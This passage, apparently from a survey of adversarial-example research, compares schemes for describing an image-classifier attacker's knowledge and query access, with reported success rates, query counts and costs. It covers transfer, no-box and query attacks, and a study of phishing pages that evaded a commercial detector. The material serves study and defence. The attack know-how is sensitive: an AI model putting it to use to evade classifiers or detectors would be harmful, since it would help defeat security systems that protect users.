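- Does the attacker know the task, including the possible inputs and outputs and what the defender is trying to minimize?
- Does the attacker know the machine-learning algorithm?
- Does the attacker know its details, such as the architecture?
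- Does the attacker know the learned parameters?
- Can the attacker send "probes" to see how the defender processes different inputs?
- Does the attacker see only the output class, or also the probabilities?

The first four questions are about knowledge and the last two about interaction access. Goodfellow uses the word "access" for both in his commentary, without discussing the division. He asks that papers on black-box scenarios "explicitly specify the amount of access they allow", because the term "black-box" is "used inconsistently in the literature".

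On one slide of his own lecture, a black-box attacker has limited knowledge, but in the commentary on that slide, such an attacker has no information about the model. A few slides later, the "purely black box setting" is one in which the attacker can't send inputs to the target. By contrast, Ge and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who can query the target, as do Demontis and colleagues on their 2019 slide.

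The most important item missing from the list is the training data. Goodfellow illustrates the purely black-box setting with the ensemble attack of Liu and colleagues, and describes the surrogates as models "trained by the attacker". In fact Liu and colleagues had downloaded them, and they had learned from the same ImageNet photographs as the target. An attacker could answer all six of Goodfellow's questions truthfully without revealing this. (He also reports that examples which fooled five surrogates always fooled the target, but the numbers on his slide are for four surrogates, and some of the examples failed.)

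### Where each scheme puts queries

The table shows where each scheme places the items that have mattered in the attacks so far.

| Item | *Wild Patterns* | FAIL | Goodfellow's slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and labels | In the text only | Absent | Listed |
| Training data | D | Instances | Absent |
| Features | X | Features | Only as the possible inputs |
| Algorithm and architecture | f | Algorithms | Listed |
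| Parameters | w | Part of Algorithms | Listed |
| What the attacker can change | Under "capability" | Leverage | On another slide |
| Whether the attacker can query | In the text only | Counted under Instances in the audit | Listed |
| How many queries | Absent | A budget constraint | Absent |
| Scores or labels | In the text only | Absent | Listed |

*Wild Patterns* uses "capability" to mean the attacker's power to manipulate data, both during and after training. Biggio and Roli mention queries only when they describe the settings. A gray-box attacker may get the target to label the surrogate data, and a black-box attacker may query it for labels or scores. The tuple is the same whether or not the attacker queries the target.

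Three attacks from earlier sections illustrate this. Liu and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network and Clarifai, and Papernot and colleagues attacked MetaMind. Only the attack on the ImageNet network relied on the target's own training images, and only the attack on MetaMind used queries, about 6,400, to prepare the adversarial examples.

In the notation of *Wild Patterns*, the attack on the ImageNet network is (D, X, f̂, ŵ), and the attacks on Clarifai and MetaMind are both (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). This notation records the shared training images but not the 6,400 labels. Goodfellow's questions distinguish the attack on MetaMind from the other two, but the only difference they show between the attacks on the ImageNet network and Clarifai is that the attacker knew the ImageNet network's labels. FAIL distinguishes the ImageNet attack from the others by its instances. Whether it also distinguishes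 the attack on Clarifai from the one on MetaMind depends on whether the 6,400 labels count as instances, as they do in the audit, or as a budget.

Only Goodfellow's list separates the attacker's queries from the attacker's knowledge, and it does so without a heading or an explanation. Adding his last two questions to Biggio and Roli's four components would distinguish all three attacks. A taxonomy published in 2023 does list interaction access separately.

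## Describing knowledge and access on separate axes

In 2020, two papers used "no-box" for an attacker who cannot query the target. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) trace the word to the 2017 paper on ZOO and say that nobody had yet studied a practical attack of this kind. Many transfer attacks had also made no queries, but most used surrogates trained on the target's own images. The no-box papers limited the attacker's data as well, though they allowed different amounts.

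### Attackers who cannot send queries

*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "NoBox", short for "non-interactive blackBox", for attacks in which the attacker cannot query the target. The attacker knows a family F of classifiers that includes the target, has a reference dataset similar to the target's training data, and can train a classifier from F. The definition limits the attacker's access but not their knowledge, since F can be as wide as every network of a certain type or as narrow as the target alone. If F contains only the target, the attacker knows the target completely, so even a white-box attacker fits the definition as long as they send no queries.

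The attack trains a generator g to achieve

max_g min_{f ∈ F} E[ J(f(g(x, y, z)), y) ]

The generator takes an image x, its label y and random numbers z, and returns an altered image within the allowed distance of x. The classifier f learns to label the altered images correctly, which lowers the loss J, while the generator learns to raise it. The attacker doesn't know which classifier in F is the target, so the generator trains against the one that is hardest to fool. Bose and colleagues solved this game exactly for linear classifiers with two labels, and found that the best attack is the fast gradient sign method computed on the hardest linear classifier to fool.

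For neural networks, they also reward f for accuracy on the unaltered reference images, which they call essential for the most effective attacks. So their attacker does need data, and the definition doesn't limit how much.

Li and colleagues allow the attacker at most 20 images from two classes, including the one to be altered. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images memorizes them and learns little else, so they train a variant of the autoencoder, the kind of network that MagNet uses to copy images. If the classes are cats and dogs, the attacker picks one picture of each as a prototype. The network learns to turn every cat picture into the prototype cat and every dog picture into the prototype dog, which it can do only by telling cats from dogs. The attacker then alters a cat picture so that the network's output moves away from the prototype cat and toward the prototype dog.

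The table shows the average accuracy of eight ImageNet networks on adversarial examples from different surrogates. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Surrogate | Images it learned from | Targets' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.29% |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 20 | 57.78% |
| Prototype autoencoder, best version | 20 | 31.26% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 36.26% |

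With 20 images, the attacker did slightly better than with a ResNet-50 trained on the targets' full training set. The comparison may favor the small surrogate, though, because Li and colleagues added a refinement to its attack that strengthens the effect on the network's inner layers, and they seem to have attacked the ResNet-50 without it. The 20 images also appear to have come from ImageNet, so the attacker still had data from the same source as the targets' training set.

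They also tested a celebrity recognition service run by Clarifai, training each surrogate on ten photographs of two people. The service's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40%, close to the 14.29% reached with a network trained on millions of faces. The large dataset helped the attacker more when the changes had to be smaller. When each pixel could change by only 0.08, accuracy fell to 33.67% with the small surrogates and 21.85% with the large network.

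Two years later, *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described an earlier attempt as no-box only "in a loose sense". Its own attacker has no surrogate and no dataset, yet fooled ten ImageNet networks 98.13% of the time on average. By then "no-box" could mean an attacker with a large reference dataset, with 20 images or with none. None of the three sends queries, so the term was consistent about access, though not about what the attacker knew.

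### A grid of queries, feedback and data

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, gave access its own axes. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security.) They collected 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by four properties:

- Query access: whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt.
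- Feedback: whether the target returns only a label, scores for the top few labels, or scores for all of them.
- Quality of data: whether the attacker's data overlaps with the target's completely, partly or not at all, in its images or its labels. Other data from the same source counts as complete overlap.
- Quantity of data: whether the attacker has enough to train a useful model.

Pretrained networks complicate the axes for the amount and quality of an attacker's data. An attacker who downloads one may own no photographs, yet still benefits from those the network learned from. Suya and colleagues therefore record whether the attack uses such a network. They count the attacker's own data as zero and judge data quality by the network's training data.

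The table applies their axes to three attacks from earlier sections.

| | Papernot and colleagues on MetaMind, MNIST seeds | Transfer between ImageNet networks | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Yes | No | Yes |
| Feedback | Label | None | All scores |
| Quality of data | Complete overlap | Complete overlap | No data, listed as no overlap |
| Quantity of data | Insufficient | Insufficient, but with a ready-made network | Insufficient |

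Unlike *Wild Patterns* and FAIL, the grid has an axis for queries, and it separates all three. The hand-drawn MetaMind run is harder to place. The drawings had the target's ten labels but came from a different source. If that counts as partial overlap, the run belongs in a cell that Suya and colleagues marked as empty.

An attacker with 20 ImageNet pictures is very different from one who has downloaded a network trained on 1.2 million pictures, but both fall in the same cell, insufficient data with complete overlap. Only the note about ready-made networks distinguishes them.

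The grid also has no axis for the architecture, the training procedure, the defense or the preprocessing. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network from a defended copy and from an undefended copy. The grid therefore puts both attacks in the same cell, although the attack from the defended copy did far more damage.

### The empty half

The table has four columns for query access and feedback, and six rows for the data axes. Half of its 24 cells are empty. Eight of the empty cells describe an attacker with plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's. Suya and colleagues think this is perhaps the most relevant case in practice, since anyone can collect somewhat similar pictures from the internet but few can access the source of a company's private ones.

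Part of this gap comes from how the attacks were counted. Richards and colleagues had enough data to train surrogates on a set that overlapped only partly with the target's, but the grid lists their attack under ready-made surrogates with insufficient data. The gap is still real for attackers who can query, since none of the 164 attacks combines queries with a large, imperfectly matched dataset.

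The column for the top few scores contains only one attack, by Ilyas and colleagues, although many commercial services return exactly these scores. To see whether a better method could easily be developed, Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack, a score-based method that tries random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps those that help. In their test, the target returned its top label and that label's score, and the attacker had up to 100,000 queries to make it return a chosen label. The adapted attack clearly beat the one by Ilyas and colleagues as the number of queries grew, but it mostly lost to SignFlip, an attack that uses only the label.

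An attacker who sees the score can't really be worse off than one who doesn't, because they can always ignore it and run SignFlip. The result reflects the published methods, which make poor use of a single score. Success rates from different cells are also hard to compare, since a low rate may mean that the attacker has little information or that nobody has worked much on that case.

### The same surrogates for every attack

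The grid also helped Suya and colleagues find an unfair comparison. The ODS-RGF attack uses surrogates to choose which changes to try on the target. Its developers had found that ODS-RGF needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues built a hybrid attack that uses the same four surrogates. It crafts an adversarial example on the surrogates, sends it to the target, and starts the Square Attack only if that example fails.

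| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid of transfer and Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

With equal access to the surrogates, the ranking reversed, with a more than tenfold difference. The hybrid needs few queries on average because an example that transfers takes only one. If, for instance, 95% of the examples transferred at once and the rest needed the usual 2,317 queries, the average would be about 117. The original comparison had therefore measured the benefit of having surrogates at least as much as that of the new method.

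This single experiment tested attackers who see every score and whose surrogates match the target well. If the surrogates were trained on different data, fewer examples would transfer on the first try, and the hybrid would lose some of its advantage.

### Why some attackers cannot be ranked

An attacker who sees one score and an attacker who sees only a label are easy to rank, but the ImageNet transfer attacker and the ZOO attacker are not, because the first has training data and the second has queries. In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) determine which attackers can be compared.

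They describe everything an attacker has as a set of oracles. An oracle here is anything that hands over information, whether it answers queries or simply supplies a dataset. The oracles fall into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and the defense. Oracle B dominates oracle A, written A ⊏ B, if an efficient program can work out A's output from B's. For the model, this gives

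labels ⊏ scores ⊏ parameters

An attacker who has the scores can read off the winning label, and one who has the parameters can compute the scores. No program can turn labels into the target's training images, or the images into the target's labels for new inputs, so neither of those oracles ranks above the other. The oracles therefore form a partial order, meaning that some pairs are ranked and others are not. An attacker who has both the label and training-image oracles ranks above one who has only one of them.

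The three attacks in the earlier table can't be ranked against one another, because each attacker has something that each of the others lacks. The ZOO attacker gets better feedback than the MetaMind attacker but has no seed images. The ImageNet transfer attacker has the training images but gets no outputs from the target. The five-level scale of 2015 imposed a single order on such attackers.

The order doesn't account for query limits or educated guesses. Each query oracle tracks how many queries remain, but the definition of dominance compares only the outputs. Read strictly, it ranks ten queries that return scores above ten thousand that return labels. Dominance also requires that the program recover the information itself, so it doesn't cover inferences like those of Oh and colleagues, who could usually infer a network's family from its answers.

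### An attack as a game

Fenaux and Kerschbaum then place the attacker in a game with fixed rules:

1. The defender trains the model.
2. The attacker uses the available oracles to alter an image, and tests whether the change is small or inconspicuous enough. If not, the attacker tries again.
3. The defender applies the real version of that test. If the image fails, the attacker loses.
4. The defender runs any preprocessing and defenses and classifies the image.
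5. The attacker wins if the label is wrong or, in a targeted attack, if it is the chosen one.

In most experiments the test in steps 2 and 3 is the limit ε on the change to each pixel, which both sides know, but the rules also allow for an attacker who has only a rough idea of what the defender would notice. The defender goes first, which answers Goodfellow's question about the order of moves. Preprocessing belongs in step 4, but there is no separate oracle for an attacker who knows how a service resizes its pictures.

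Success rates reward attacks on bad classifiers, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose a score that subtracts the errors the model makes anyway:

score = (error rate under attack)² − (error rate without attack)²

For a ResNet-50 that misclassified 24.39% of ordinary pictures and 95.56% of attacked ones, the score is 0.9556² − 0.2439² ≈ 0.85.

As a worked example, they fill in a table for the attackers in Mądry and colleagues' paper. The table lists the attacker with the defended copy as knowing the defense and the one with the undefended copy as not knowing it. But despite the scheme's precision, they misread the original paper and list both attackers as having the target's scores, although neither attack made any queries.

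### What 20 recent papers assumed

Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers, most of them from 2022 or later, and examined 20 closely. Most of the transfer attacks whose results they compared trained surrogates with the target's own training procedure. None of the papers stated this as an assumption, and papers from 2016 to 2018 had often left out such assumptions too.

The table shows average error rates for three attacks on undefended ImageNet networks, each run both as a transfer attack and with access to the target's parameters. In the transfer version, the attacker has the training data, the training procedure and a list of possible architectures.

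| Attack | Transfer version | With the target's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LGV | 72.4% | 97.1% |
| ATA | 79.7% | 100% |
| BIA | 93.5% | 97.8% |

Two query attacks with no access to data did as well as attacks with access to the model's parameters. One used the model's output scores and had a success rate of 98.5%, and the other used only its output labels and reached 99.5%.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer "might not be as difficult as previously thought". The BIA result supports them for an attacker with this much knowledge. But three attackers with the same listed knowledge were up to 21 points apart, partly because some methods are better and partly because the targets and permitted changes differed from paper to paper. ATA could rewrite 1,024 pixels completely, while BIA could change every pixel a little.

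They also argue that the data is critical, citing results on CIFAR-10. BIA caused errors on only 47.2% of the images when its surrogate was trained on a different kind of data. The attack by Bose and colleagues reached 92.6% in a version that used the target's own training images, although the NoBox definition requires only similar ones. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the two papers used different attacks on different networks, and the BIA target was a custom model that no other paper had tested. The experiments that changed only the data, such as those of Inkawhich and colleagues, are better evidence.

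### Eight ways to mismatch the target

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled test of the attacker's knowledge. They had tried to attack large technology companies' services but couldn't work out how to train a surrogate, because they didn't know what data, classes or architecture the companies used. Their scheme, DUMB, classifies attacks by whether the attacker and the target have the same dataset source, model architecture and balance, meaning the proportion of training images in each class. This gives eight cases, from C1, where all three match, to C8, where none do.

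They built two datasets for each of three tasks (bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women), one from Bing's image search and one from Google's. With four levels of class balance and three architectures, that made 72 networks. Each network served as the surrogate for attacks on every network trained for the same task. With seven published attacks and six simple edits, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square, the total came to 12,960 tests.

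The architecture mattered most. All the published attacks did better in the four cases where it matched, and Alecci and colleagues describe them as almost unsuccessful in the other four. The best attack, a version of the fast gradient sign method designed for transfer, nearly always succeeded on pictures of men and women in four of the eight cases. In one-to-one comparisons, the simple edits beat the published attacks 24% to 30% of the time, depending on the task, and did so most often when the architectures differed.

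These results are less favorable to the attacker than the earlier ones on ImageNet, where surrogates with other architectures often worked well. This may be partly because most of the seven attacks were not designed to transfer.

The evidence is weaker for the other two factors, data source and class balance. Alecci and colleagues conclude that a different data source can hurt the attack, but their statistical test compares surrogates trained on Bing images attacking Google targets with the reverse. The sources are mismatched in both cases, so the test can't show what an attacker loses by not having the right one. They also found that when one class made up only 20% of the target's training images, pictures of that class were easy to disguise whatever balance the surrogate had. This seems to come more from a weakness in the target than from the attacker knowing its balance.

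C1 also differs from what its description suggests, because its surrogate was the target itself. The surrogate had to match the target in data, balance and architecture, and there was only one network for each combination. Alecci and colleagues therefore call C1 white-box. The scheme has no category for an attacker who trains an independent copy, which Mądry and colleagues considered the worst case for transfer.

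In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to networks hardened by adversarial training. They ran more than 130,000 evaluations with 13 attacks, again on three image tasks, and found that the best defense depends on the model, the dataset and the attacker's situation. DUMB describes the surrogate in useful detail, but none of its eight cases covers queries to the target.

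### The NIST definitions

Standards bodies have also tried to fix the vocabulary. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a taxonomy meant to give researchers and security engineers common terms. It separates what an attacker can do from what the attacker knows. Query access appears in a list of six capabilities, next to such things as control over the training data. White-box, black-box and gray-box come under knowledge:

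- A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the settings used in training.
- A black-box attacker has "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all", and may have query access.
- Gray-box covers the range in between. The examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who has data distributed like the training data and knows the features.

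ZOO fits the black-box definition well, and NIST lists this kind of method under black-box attacks. The definition doesn't cover preprocessing, which the ZOO experiments left out.

The MetaMind attack is harder to label. The attacker had 150 images from the target's own collection, and access to data distributed like the training data is one of the taxonomy's gray-box examples. The same attack would be black-box if it used hand-drawn digits instead. NIST discusses the attack in a separate part on transfer and says Papernot and colleagues trained their surrogate with "score-based queries", but the attack used only labels. The error matters because the taxonomy divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker sees scores or labels.

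NIST classifies transfer attacks between ImageNet networks inconsistently. Under its definitions of attacker knowledge they are gray-box, because the attacker has the full training set, but its overview of evasion attacks lists transfer among the methods for black-box settings. The more detailed section on black-box evasion describes an attacker who can query the model and has no prior knowledge of the training data. Most ImageNet transfer attacks don't fit that description, because the attacker has the training data and can't query the model.

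Papers could avoid this ambiguity by reporting one entry from each of the two lists. For example, "query access: labels only; knowledge: similar data" describes the MetaMind attack better than "black-box," "gray-box" or "white-box" does. The taxonomy has the terms for such a description, but it still uses "black-box" for a kind of knowledge in one place and for a combination of knowledge and access in another.

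### Cost and the rest of the system

All of these schemes describe an attacker facing a model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) object that this is too narrow, because in practice a model is one component of a larger system, and other components may have nothing to do with machine learning. They call for precise descriptions of attackers that take cost into account.

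Their main case is a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. It combines several models and sends the pages it is unsure about to human analysts. According to NIST's summary of the study, they identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such pages. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and did not appear to have used any of the optimization methods from the research literature.

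An experiment on the model alone would leave out the analysts, who review pages the detector is unsure about. The attacker therefore needs a page that the detector confidently misclassifies or one that also fools people. None of the schemes above accounts for this review, except perhaps through the defender's test in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game.

The case is weaker as evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the 4,600 pages were those the detector had classified with low confidence. That sample would exclude any page the detector misclassified with high confidence, which is the result a well-made gradient attack is designed to produce. The study shows that attackers use simple methods and that these can confuse a modern system, but it doesn't show what else gets through.

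The point about cost is easier to accept, as the earlier attacks show. At Clarifai's price, the queries for a single ZOO picture would cost about $920, while the 6,400 labels for the MetaMind surrogate would cost about $15, and the surrogate could be reused for every later picture. Recording "queries: yes" for both leaves out most of what an attacker with a budget would want to know.

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps, but Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker cares about how long those steps take. They compared SMI-FGSM and MIDI-FGSM, two relatives of the momentum attack. SMI-FGSM did slightly better after 100 steps, but MIDI-FGSM did better when each had 30 minutes per batch of images, because its steps were nearly twice as fast.

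People who build these systems seem to share some of the doubts. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compares the attackers assumed in research with the answers of 271 industrial practitioners. Every type of attack it considers could apply to some system in use, but research was often "too generous with the attacker", assuming knowledge that outsiders frequently lack in practice.

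### Knowledge and access in 2026 papers

Papers from 2026 still vary in whether they state both the attacker's knowledge and the attacker's access. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) is about programs that detect network intrusions. It doubts gradient attacks in that setting for two separate reasons: a real attacker doesn't have the model's gradients, and outsiders aren't meant to be able to query the system. It considers simple, blind changes the most practical attack because they require "no model knowledge, no query access".

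*Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, from January of the same year, does not specify query access in any of its four cases. It also uses "white box" for the case where the attacker's dataset and architecture both match the target's, although an attacker can have both without having the target's parameters.
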